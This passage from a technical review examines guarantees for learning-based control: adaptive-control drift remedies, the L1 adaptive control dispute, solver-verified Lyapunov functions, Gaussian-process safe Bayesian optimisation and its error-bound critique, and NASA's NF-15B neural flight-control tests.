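Suppose that f(x) is really 0.1 everywhere, the target is zero, and the network has only one function, φ(x) = x. No multiple of x can imitate a constant, so the best weight is zero and ε is 0.1. The update law becomes dŴ/dt = γ·x², which is never negative, so the weight can only go up. It acts as extra feedback. The total gain is g = k + Ŵ, and x sits at about 0.1/g. With k = 2 and γ = 100, the gain after t seconds is roughly

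g³ = 8 + 3t

An operator would see the tracking error shrink from 0.05 to 0.005 in about 44 minutes, while the gain rises from 2 to 20. If the real plant has two lags of 0.1 seconds each that the designer left out, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 20.

Engineers have three usual remedies. One is a dead zone, which stops the learning while the error is inside the band. Let e′ be the amount by which the error sticks out of the band, and use e′ in place of e in the update law and in V. Then

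dV/dt ≤ −k·e′²

so V never rises, the weights stay bounded and the error does settle into the band. In the example the weight would never move. The designer has to know ε, though, to set the width of the zone.

Leakage pulls the weights steadily back towards zero:

dŴ/dt = γ·(e·φ(x) − σ·Ŵ)

With σ = 0.001, the weight in the example stops at about 1.1 and the total gain at 3.1. But leakage also pulls on weights that are correct. Nguyen, in *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation*, gives a full proof for a neural flight controller at NASA that uses a version called e-modification, in which the leakage is proportional to the size of the error. For the one-state plant, the same argument shows that V falls whenever

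|e| > (ε + μ·|W|²/2)/k

where μ is the strength of the leakage and |W| the size of the ideal weights. With μ = 0.1 and |W| = 2, the threshold triples from 0.05 to 0.15. It would stay above zero even if the network could copy the plant perfectly.

Even 0.15 does not directly limit the tracking error, because V also includes the weight error, and one can grow while the other shrinks. If the weights and the tracking error start at zero, these numbers guarantee a tracking error of at most 2.45 for γ = 1 and 0.25 for γ = 100. Faster learning therefore gives a much tighter guarantee, but Nguyen warns that it reduces robustness in practice, because it produces rapid oscillations that can excite unmodelled dynamics.

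The last remedy, projection, puts a hard limit on the weights. In the example, a ceiling of 5 would hold the gain at 7, well below the level that causes trouble. The designer then has to pick a range wide enough to contain the ideal weights without knowing what they are.

### Which assumptions an engineer can check

The proof assumes that the state stays in the region where the network is accurate to within ε. This is nearly circular, because the bound on the tracking error keeps the state in the region but is proved only while the state is there. A designer can avoid the circularity by keeping the target far enough inside the region's edge. With the dead zone, γ = 100 and an initial weight error of at most 2, a tracking error that starts at zero never exceeds 0.25, so a margin of 0.25 is enough. The limit on the initial weight error is still a guess. But sensors can show at any moment whether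 the state is inside the region, so a monitor can at least hand over to another controller when the state leaves.

The bound ε is the hardest assumption to establish. The theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function gives no value of ε for a particular network on an incompletely measured plant. Engineers can measure the plant at sample points and compare the results with the network's output. At 100 points per variable, this takes 100 measurements for one state variable and a trillion for six. To bound the error between those points, they also need a limit on how steeply f can change. Schoellig and colleagues list such regularity limits as the basis for hard error bounds on neural models. Losing part of a wing changes an aircraft's f, so a value of ε established beforehand may no longer hold, and coping with such damage was one of the main reasons for wanting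 a network on board.

Actuator limits are easy to look up but hard to fit into the proof, since the control law may command any u. If the actuator stops at ±1 and f(x) is 1.5, x climbs whatever the network does, and the weights keep adapting to an error that no command could remove. Nguyen lists adaptation under position and rate limits among the open challenges. Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, point to pseudo-control hedging, which stops the network from adapting to errors that the actuator's limits cause.

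The proof also assumes that a positive u pushes x upwards. If the sign were wrong, the feedback would drive the error away from zero. Rysdyk and Calise need a slightly stronger assumption, because their network's output affects the error it is meant to cancel. They assume that the mapping from output to error is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks differences. With a single control, the model's estimate of the control's effect must have the right sign and be more than half the true effect. The same condition keeps the factor 1 − b/m in the cruise-control example between −1 and 1. Engineers can measure the control's effect on a healthy aircraft in ordinary flight. It is less certain after damage, or at speeds where the air loads twist the wing so far that the ailerons work backwards.

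Finally, the derivation assumes that there is no lag between u and x and no noise in the measurement of x. Rohrs and colleagues showed that the guarantees from the earlier proofs can fail when these same assumptions don't hold. Tests can find lags only up to some frequency, so they cannot rule out faster ones.

An engineer can check some of these assumptions by measuring the control's sign and the actuator's limits and by monitoring the state, but has to justify the rest by argument.

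Anderson adds that bounded signals may still be destructive. The X-15's limit cycle, for example, was bounded. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) likewise calls boundedness, and even eventual convergence to the target, weak properties for an adaptive loop. Aircraft designers need to know how large the error can get in the first few seconds after a fault.

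### L1 adaptive control and its critics

Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues designed L1 adaptive control with certification in mind (*L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2011). Commercial aviation accepts flight control laws based on stability margins calculated at every operating point, and the researchers wanted an adaptive controller that could offer comparable margins at a lower testing cost.

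The idea fits into a one-state plant with an unknown number θ:

dx/dt = −a·x + u − θ·x

The designer picks a, the desired speed of response. A predictor runs the same equation in software with an estimate θ̂ in place of θ, and the gap between the predicted and the measured x drives the estimate. If θ is never larger than θmax and the adaptation gain is Γ, the gap never exceeds

2·θmax/√Γ

With θmax = 1 and Γ = 10,000 this is 0.02, and it holds from the first instant. A small gap does not show that the loop is stable, because the plant and the predictor could diverge together. So the controller doesn't apply the correction θ̂·x directly. It passes it through a low-pass filter with bandwidth c, which removes the rapid oscillations that fast adaptation produces:

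du/dt = −c·(u − θ̂·x)

Hovakimyan and colleagues claim that this separates adaptation from robustness. Only the computer's speed limits how fast the estimate can change, the filter sets the stability margins, and the loop needs neither persistent excitation nor a gain schedule. The proof requires that a measure of how much uncertainty the filter leaves uncorrected, multiplied by the uncertainty's largest possible size, stays below one.

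Dobrokhodov and colleagues tested the claim in flight on the Rohrs counterexample, the benchmark that had done the field the most damage. Their group included L1's inventors and Lena Valavani, who had co-written the counterexample. They took a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot, added an adaptive loop to improve its control of the turn rate, and inserted an extra lag in software to simulate the unmodelled dynamics. Then they commanded a turn rate that oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, the frequency at which the lag reverses the sign of the response.

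The conventional adaptive law drifted, as it had in 1982, until its commands to the autopilot exceeded 100 degrees per second. With e-modification, the aircraft stayed stable but could not follow even the constant part of the command. The L1 controller kept the aircraft stable and followed the constant part but not the oscillation, whose frequency was well above the filter's bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second. When the oscillation was at 0.3 radians per second, the controller tracked it well. The theory had predicted this gradual loss of performance.

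NASA also flew an L1 controller on a subscale model of a transport aircraft. According to *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, from Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois, it was the main controller, not an addition to another one, and a single set of parameters kept the model under control past the stall, as its speed fell from 80 knots to 40.

These flights show that L1 avoids the drift that made earlier adaptive laws fail. They give less evidence about whether adaptation was worth having. In a ground simulation with the real autopilot hardware, Dobrokhodov and colleagues jammed an aileron. The L1 loop recovered in about 15 seconds, but the autopilot alone recovered almost fully in about 20. In an earlier demonstration of such recoveries, the team had deliberately detuned the autopilot.

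In 2014, Petros Ioannou and six colleagues, among them Narendra and Annaswamy, criticized the method in *L1-Adaptive Control*. For a simple plant with a measurable state, they found that inserting the filter worsens the bounds on both performance and robustness compared with the ordinary scheme. They added that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical instability and make the loop less robust to unmodelled dynamics. In a related paper, *What is L1 adaptive control*, Ioannou and two co-authors call some of the comparisons in L1's favour misleading because they do not show what causes the improvement.

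Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, made the most damaging argument, and it takes only a few lines. By the plant equation, u − θ·x equals dx/dt + a·x. Put this into the filter equation:

du/dt = −c·(dx/dt + a·x) + c·(θ̂ − θ)·x

Integrating gives, apart from a constant,

u = −c·x − c·a·∫x dt + c·∫(θ̂ − θ)·x dt

The terms in x and its integral form a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the standard fixed controller in industry. The designer sets its gains, c and c·a, which contain no information about the plant. All the learning is in the remaining term. Ortega and Panteley prove that (θ̂ − θ)·x goes to zero whenever the loop's signals stay bounded, and that if the PI controller cannot stabilise the plant, the L1 controller can't either. They were not surprised that L1 had succeeded in applications, since PI controllers are robust and reject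 constant disturbances.

Hovakimyan's group called the claims of Ioannou and colleagues "plainly wrong" on its University of Illinois website and published a rebuttal. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), by engineers who use L1 and side with its inventors, goes through the dispute point by point. It argues that the critics analysed a different controller, one that filters only the input to the reference model, whereas L1 filters the signal that goes to both the plant and the predictor. A cap on how fast the estimate can change deals with the numerical trouble. The filter adds delay, but a wider filter adds less. The PI result covers one class of L1 controllers while their limits are inactive, and ordinary adaptive control also approaches a PI controller in the same limiting case.

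The two sides are closer on the central fact than their tone suggests. Ortega and Panteley quote a 2011 paper from Hovakimyan's own group which says that L1 controllers approximate a non-adaptive linear controller. Supporters see this as the purpose of the design, because it lets engineers predict the loop's behaviour with the classical methods that certification already uses. Critics reply that an engineer could just install the linear controller. The critics have the better case for the simple plants in the dispute, because a fixed PI controller is easier to certify and gives up little performance. Their argument supports the view that engineers kept learning out of many loops because it added too little, even where it came with a proof. But the argument doesn't apply to every L1 design, and it doesn't refute the flight results.

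### Lyapunov functions that a solver checks

In all these proofs a person wrote down V. For a complicated plant there may be no obvious choice of V, so researchers now train a network to represent it and check the result with a solver. The procedure takes the controller's weights as fixed and the plant's equations as given. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows the procedure on the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with two states. The solver must prove that dV/dt is negative wherever V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. The lower level excludes a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where dV/dt shrinks to zero and a strict inequality is hard to prove.

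Testing sample points would leave gaps, so the solver works with whole boxes of states. Take dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x², which give

dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴

On the box from 0.1 to 0.9, the term −2x² is at most −0.02 and the term 2x⁴ is at most 1.31. These bounds allow a sum as high as 1.29, so they don't prove that the sum is negative. The solver therefore splits the box. On the piece from 0.85 to 0.9, the same method gives an upper bound of −1.45 + 1.31, which proves that the sum is negative there. Sixteen pieces of width 0.05 cover the interval. In six dimensions, the same grid would have almost 17 million boxes. Practical solvers use tighter bounds and split only where they must, but the computation required still grows steeply with the number of states and neurons.

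*Hyperlyve* (May 2026) presents a method that divides the state space along the network's internal boundaries. It verified a Lyapunov network of 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds, about 25 minutes. On the same network, the general-purpose solver alpha-beta-CROWN had neither proved nor disproved anything after two hours. On a 50-neuron network, alpha-beta-CROWN nearly finished in two hours, proving one of the two conditions everywhere and the other in seven of eight parts of the region.

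A certificate of this kind removes some of the older assumptions. The solver checks the whole region, and weights that never change cannot drift. But it checks the equations it receives, and the real plant differs from them by some δ. If that error can be as large as 0.1, the example needs

−2x² + 2x⁴ + 0.2·|x| < 0

which holds only for |x| between about 0.10 and 0.94, where the exact model allowed everything between 0 and 1. The engineer still has to supply the 0.1.

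## Gaussian-process models and the limits of their error bounds

A stability proof for a loop with a learned model needs a bound on the model's error, and a neural network does not come with one. A Gaussian process (GP) seemed to provide it, because it attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. Engineers could fit a GP to measurements of the plant, treat its uncertainty as the error bound, and design a controller that works for every plant within that bound. According to *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025), GPs also do well with little data, which helps when each measurement requires running a real machine.

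### How a GP arrives at its uncertainty

The engineer first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how strongly the unknown function's values at two points should be correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s² is the variance before any data arrive and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Suppose there are N measurements, listed in y, with noise of variance v. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, and c the list of kernel values between those points and a new point x. If the prior mean is zero, the GP's prediction at x has

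mean μ(x) = cᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ c

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value, and the data reduce it. The measured values y appear only in the formula for the mean, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the engineer measured and not on the values, even if they are surprising.

Take s² = 1, v = 0.01 and a single measurement at x = 0. At x = 1 the variance is

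σ²(1) = 1 − k(1, 0)² / 1.01

With a length-scale of 1, k(1, 0) is 0.61 and the standard deviation is about 0.80. With a length-scale of 3, k(1, 0) is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.34. The same measurement gives less than half the uncertainty, purely because the engineer assumed a smoother function. If the measured value was 1, the two GPs predict 0.60 and 0.94. If the true value is −0.5, the first GP is wrong by 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The second is wrong by 4.3, which should almost never happen.

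Engineers usually pick the length-scale that makes the recorded data most likely. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this search can stop at a poor local optimum, and the formulas above then treat the result as certain. Schoellig and colleagues fitted a GP to a terrain profile with a gap in the measurements and found that badly chosen kernel settings made the GP overconfident. A GP can therefore indicate where data are missing but not that its kernel is wrong.

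### Planning with an uncertain model

Roderick Murray-Smith, Juš Kocijan and Carl Rasmussen were among those who brought Gaussian processes (GPs) into control in the early 2000s. In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Rasmussen published PILCO, a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for a GP's uncertainty when planning, so it can learn a task from few trials. Other groups built GPs into model predictive control (MPC).

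MPC has to predict many steps ahead, which makes the GP's uncertainty estimate less reliable. The first prediction is uncertain, so the second starts from an uncertain state, and the exact distribution of the predicted states soon becomes intractable. Most methods approximate it by a Gaussian at every step. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that these methods also usually ignore correlations between steps that aren't adjacent. Suppose the model's error in predicting a car's speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 km/h per step. If the car stays in nearly the same state for ten steps, the error is nearly the same each time, and the total error has a standard deviation of about 1 km/h. Treating the errors as independent gives 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32 km/h.

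Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, accepted such approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees" and tested the result on miniature remote-controlled race cars. Their controller kept a simple physics model of the car and used a GP only for the difference between that model's predictions and the measured motion. It narrowed the usable track as the predicted uncertainty in the car's position grew. They drove 20 laps with the physics model alone, trained the GP on 325 data points, and drove 20 more.

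| | Physics model alone | With the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans computed within the 20 ms available | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The car also drove more consistently and largely stopped making the errors that had led to small collisions with the track's edge. But Hewing and colleagues say that the physics model was not well tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how much a GP would add to a carefully tuned one. The safety margin was thin, at one standard deviation of the predicted position, and it applied only to the first 20 of the 30 planning steps. If the errors are Gaussian, a car that drives right at the limit of such a margin can cross the track's edge about one time in six, which may be an acceptable risk for a toy car.

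### Tuning a quadrotor without crashing it

A GP can also model a controller's performance as a function of its settings, without a model of the plant. Bayesian optimisation uses such a GP to choose which settings to try next. The ordinary version tends to try settings far from those already tested, because they are the most informative, but they may make a real machine unstable.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tries only settings that the GP considers safe. It computes a lower bound on performance,

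μ(a) − β·σ(a)

for each setting a, and admits the setting only if this bound is above a safety threshold. Here β is a number that sets how cautious the algorithm is. Among the admitted settings it tries the most uncertain one that could either be the best or reveal that further settings are safe.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first demonstration on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The algorithm tuned two gains of the position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would have crashed the drone. Each trial was a five-second, one-metre move. After 30 trials the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without trying any setting that performed below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable controller.

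Thirty trials without a violation are encouraging but limited evidence of safety. Even if each trial had carried an independent 5 per cent risk of one, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in five.

In 2017 Berkenkamp, Krause and others extended the approach to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the GP models the plant itself. As Scampicchio and colleagues describe it, the method finds a policy that stabilises the plant from a set of states, gathers data safely, and uses the improved model to enlarge that set. It guarantees safety at all times with a chosen probability, provided the model's errors satisfy a mathematical condition.

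### The condition behind the safety claims

Two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a Gaussian at a single point. A safety proof needs much more, since the band has to contain the true function f at every point and after every measurement. For a chosen failure probability p, the theorems state that

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for all x and at all times

with probability at least 1 − p. One of the tightest formulas for β, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, is

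β = B + (R/√v) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/v) / p))

R describes the size of the real noise, and v is the noise variance the engineer gave the GP. For the single measurement in the earlier example, with R = 0.1 and p = 0.01, β is B + 4.3.

The remaining term, B, is an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function. The norm measures how hard it is to build the function out of copies of the kernel, and fast variation makes it large. One copy of the kernel, a bump of height 1 and width ℓ, has a norm of 1. For a Gaussian bump of height 1 and some other width w, with ℓ = 1, the norm satisfies

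norm² = w² / √(2w² − 1)

The norm is 2.4 at w = 0.71, but at w = 0.70 the expression under the root is negative, the bump has no finite norm, and the theorem does not apply whatever B the engineer picks. The two bumps are too similar to tell apart on a graph, let alone in noisy measurements.

This is central to the long criticism of safe learning with GPs by Christian Fiedler, Sebastian Trimpe and their colleagues. In the 2024 paper they review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and find none that turns an engineer's usual knowledge of a plant into an upper limit. Formulas that use the function's values at finitely many points give only lower limits. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe had suggested in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) that domain knowledge could supply the limit, but they left the method to future work.

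They also found that hardly anyone had used the theorems as stated. The older formulas for β gave bands too wide to be useful, so researchers chose a constant instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 on the quadrotor, and others used 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt before theirs used a constant chosen this way, so the published safety proofs did not cover the software that ran on the robots.

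### How often the bounds fail

To find out whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each one they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the function. On average, the band failed to do so in 27 per cent of cases, and the failure rate varied greatly between functions.

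They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with that norm. The last column of the results shows the algorithm's average progress from the safety threshold toward the best possible performance.

| Choice of β | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
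| From theory, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| From theory, norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| From theory, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

The theorem's guarantee holds when B is right. If B is too small, the violations return, and on the worst function they occurred at 13 times the 1 per cent rate the user had allowed. A high guess for B is safe but often leaves the algorithm unable to explore at all.

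These percentages do not predict failure rates on real machines. The functions were artificial and had a single input, and the researchers chose the norm of 10. Nobody knows whether the quadrotor's performance function had a larger or smaller norm, so the clean trials can't settle the matter either.

The bound can also fail if the length-scale is too long. Fiedler and colleagues proved in 2021 that the bound for the squared-exponential kernel still holds when the length-scale is too short. But when they used 0.5 for functions whose true length-scale was 0.2, the band failed more often than allowed for 6 of 50 functions at a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent, and for 13 of 50 at 0.01 per cent. A wider band designed to tolerate the wrong kernel contained every function, but its average width was about 95, while the measurement noise was only 0.5. Berkenkamp and colleagues had argued that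 an engineer can usually choose cautious kernel settings, such as short length-scales, and accept slower learning. The proof supports them only partly, because B is still unknown even when the length-scale is cautious.

Scampicchio and colleagues view the heuristics more favourably. They agree that the theoretical bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, but consider a careful choice of β very useful in practice. Fiedler and colleagues accept that the heuristics have worked on robots, but object to using them where no violation is tolerable, because there the engineer can't first test which values of β cause accidents. That objection is right, and it applies to most systems for which a safety guarantee would be worth having.

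### Proposed repairs

Some repairs estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the optimisation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and reports a test of its algorithm on a real inverted pendulum. Any such estimate needs a further assumption, because functions with arbitrarily large norms can fit any finite set of measurements. The early measurements also have to be safe, although no reliable estimate is available yet to ensure this.

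*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) makes the choice of B less critical. It computes the band by convex optimisation, assuming limits on both the norm and the noise. In one test with heavy noise and measurements on a regular grid, the band's average width was about 20, compared with 1,090 for the GP bound. Doubling the assumed norm widened the new band by only a fifth but doubled the GP's. An engineer could therefore choose a generous value for the norm, though the band would still depend on a guess. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, avoid scaling the GP's variance, but their global bounds concern expected extreme values, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit for a particular plant.

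Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs a limit L on how steeply performance can change with the settings, and a limit E on the noise. After measuring a performance y at one setting, it accepts another setting at distance d if

y − E − L·d ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. With y = 5, E = 1, L = 8 and h = 0, every setting within a distance of 0.5 is safe. If the two limits are correct, this holds with certainty and not just with high probability. The GP only decides which of the safe settings to try, so a bad kernel or a bad β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. On the same test functions LoSBO had no violations and reached 90.9 per cent of the possible performance, better than any version of SafeOpt.

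That comparison favours LoSBO somewhat, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent. On a real plant, the engineer would have to get L from physics or a detailed simulation. Engineers at least know how to think about a slope, but it can be hardest to bound near the point of danger. In the cruise-control example, where each step multiplies the speed error by a factor r, the sum of all future squared errors after an initial error of 1 is 1/(1 − r²). The slope of this sum with respect to r is about 2 at r = 0.5 and about 200 at r = 0.95. The slope grows without limit as r approaches 1, where the loop becomes unstable, so no single L covers the whole range.

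Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) tell control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure that a SafeOpt-type algorithm is safe in practice if it relies on a bound on the norm. At the time, they were working on applying their alternative to a car's tracking controller.

### The cost of computing

Fitting a GP takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Predicting the variance at a new point takes time proportional to the square of that number. A controller that records a measurement every 20 milliseconds collects 10,000 of them in under four minutes, and the matrix K then has 100 million entries.

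The usual remedy is to summarise the data with a small number M of representative points, called inducing points. Fitting then takes time proportional to N·M², and predicting each variance takes time proportional to M². The race car's model used 10 inducing points for its 325 measurements, which cuts the work of predicting each variance by a factor of about 1,000. Engineers can also discard some of the data or split it among several small GPs.

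These shortcuts can change a model's uncertainty estimates as well as its speed. Scampicchio and colleagues report that one early method can produce overconfident predictions. They also report that FITC, the method in the race car, tends to underestimate the noise and that its accuracy is hard to assess rigorously. An engineer who has found a valid β for the full GP therefore can't assume that it holds for the version fast enough to run.

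Updating the GP while the plant runs adds to the difficulty. Researchers have mostly limited full updates to slow plants, such as simulated algae reactors. An update also changes the model that the controller's guarantees depend on, so some methods require a safe backup controller or accept new data only under strict rules.

### Where GP controllers have been used

Scampicchio and colleagues list the published applications of GP-based MPC and note whether each has an analysis of closed-loop guarantees and whether it went beyond simulation. The hardware applications include outdoor robots, robotic arms, quadrotors, race cars and building energy management. The seven entries listed with closed-loop guarantees were all tested only in simulation. The only hardware entry with even a stability analysis covers a rotary pendulum and a bicycle robot, and its controller had no constraints to satisfy.

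The list contains no certified controller and no routine use in a system whose failure could kill someone. It covers only research papers up to early 2025 on one family of GP controllers, so it could miss a company's unpublished system.

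## Flight tests of neural controllers

Neural controllers have gone further than Gaussian-process controllers, because test pilots have flown them in full-size jets. NASA ran its best-documented tests in 2006 on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, with neural networks that kept learning during flight. The aim was to help pilots survive damage to their aircraft. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots have landed severely damaged aircraft before, but usually through great skill and luck.

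### A fixed controller with 23 adjustable weights

Most of the NF-15B's controller did not learn. A reference model converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired response, and a technique called dynamic inversion worked out how to move the control surfaces to get it. Suppose the aircraft obeys

dx/dt = A·x + B·u

where x lists quantities such as the rates of rotation, u lists the positions of the control surfaces, and A and B contain aerodynamic coefficients. To produce a desired acceleration c, the controller solves for u:

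u = B⁻¹·(c − A·x)

The onboard computer had only approximate values of A and B, so an ordinary feedback loop corrected the remaining error. If damage changed the true A or B by more than this loop could handle, the networks had to adjust c until the aircraft followed the reference model again.

NASA used one network each for roll, pitch and yaw. They were sigma-pi networks, which normally add up weighted products of their inputs. The engineers left out the products to limit the number of weights, so each network multiplied every input by an adjustable weight and added the results. Burken, Hanson and colleagues list 6 inputs for roll, 7 for pitch and 10 for yaw in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. With 23 weights in total and no hidden layers, the system was closer to classical adaptive control than to what most people now call a neural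 network.

The computer updated the weights 80 times a second. The learning rule used all three usual remedies for drift: leakage, hard limits on the weights, and dead zones that stopped learning when errors were small. To set the dead zones, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with an undamaged aircraft and added 20 per cent to the errors they saw.

### The frozen stabilator and the pilots' ratings

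The F-15's stabilators, its movable horizontal tail surfaces, provide most of its control in pitch and roll. To simulate a jam, software froze the left stabilator at its position in steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching force and rolled the aircraft.

Two test pilots flew in formation with another jet and rated how well they could move back into position (gross acquisition) and hold it (fine tracking). They used the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). At Level 1 (ratings of 1 to 3), the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. At Level 2 (4 to 6), the pilot can do the task but has to work harder or accept less precision. At Level 3 (7 to 9), the pilot cannot do it adequately with a tolerable workload. The project aimed for adaptation to improve the damaged aircraft by one level, a target tied to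 a milestone set for Congress.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the ratings for formation flight. Each cell shows gross acquisition and then fine tracking:

| Left stabilator | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A | 2, 2 | – |
| Working | B | 3, 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim, first flight | A | 6, 5 | not flown |
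| Frozen at trim, later flight | A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Frozen at trim | B | 4, 4 | 4, 4 in pitch and 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2 degrees from trim | A | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Frozen 2 degrees from trim | B | 4, 3 | 3, 4 in pitch and 7 in roll |
| Frozen 4 degrees from trim | A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Frozen 4 degrees from trim | B | 4, 3 | 4, 4 in both |

Adaptation did not consistently help, and it made fine tracking much worse in two of Pilot B's three tests. Pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections get out of phase with the aircraft's motion and reinforce it.

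Pilot A's two flights with the stabilator frozen at trim show how easily such a test can mislead. On the first flight, Pilot A found the aircraft unpredictable and rated it 6 and 5. A control-channel fault ended the flight before anyone could switch on the adaptation. Pilot A then flew the same failure again, still without adaptation, and gave it 3 for both ratings. If the first flight had continued with the networks on and the ratings had improved to 3, the project would apparently have met its target, although practice alone could have produced the change.

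Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. The pilots had adapted before the networks could. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only the most severe failures, so that the tests capture their first impressions.

The fixed part of the controller also left the networks little to improve. Its feedback loop handled the failures so well that Bomben and colleagues struggled to tell what the networks contributed. An early version in the simulator had a higher gain and coped with failures almost without the networks. The networks had much to correct only after the engineers lowered the gain, which they had to do because the higher gain could have excited vibrations in the airframe. This supports the view that learning often adds too little to a good fixed controller.

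A harder task, tracking a target through a 3 g turn, also gave mixed results. With the stabilator frozen at trim, adaptation improved Pilot A's rating for gross acquisition from 5 to 3 but increased the tendency to oscillate. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, adaptation worsened Pilot B's rating for fine pitch tracking from 2.5 to 6.

### Why the aircraft oscillated in roll

To find the cause of the roll oscillation in formation flight, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight in the pitch network that fed a roll signal into the pitch command. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response but brought back some of the pitching.

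In the model, a better solution was to strengthen one weight in the roll network from 0.15 to its limit of 0.50, which restored a normal roll response with no apparent drawback. The learning rule did not make this change in flight because formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone, meant to prevent harmful learning, therefore blocked a change the controller needed. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the change but made the system more sensitive to ordinary small errors.

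Burken and colleagues report that the design came with a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. The flights did not contradict the proof, because it does not rule out bounded oscillations. Such proofs also treat the pilot's commands as an outside input, whereas a real pilot reacts to the aircraft's motion and so closes a second loop around the controller.

### The canard failures

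The other simulated failure made the aircraft less stable. The NF-15B had canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which normally moved with the angle of attack to keep it stable. To simulate the failure, software multiplied that movement by a chosen number. A value of 1 left the movement normal, and a negative value reversed it.

The networks did better here. With a multiplier of −0.5, Pilot A's formation ratings improved from 2.5 and 3 without adaptation to 2 and 2 with it, the same as for the undamaged aircraft. Pilot B's rating for fine tracking improved from 4 to 2, but the rating for gross acquisition worsened from 3 to 4. In the 3 g turn, Pilot B found pitch slightly better and roll worse. The failure was milder in flight than in the simulator, so the networks again had little to correct.

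NASA later flew more severe versions. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports how much margin the pitch loop had left. An aircraft with this failure needs a minimum amount of feedback to stay stable, so one useful measure is how far the loop's gain could fall before it became unstable. Converted from decibels, the results are:

| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, no adaptation | Tolerable fall in gain, with adaptation |
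|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown |

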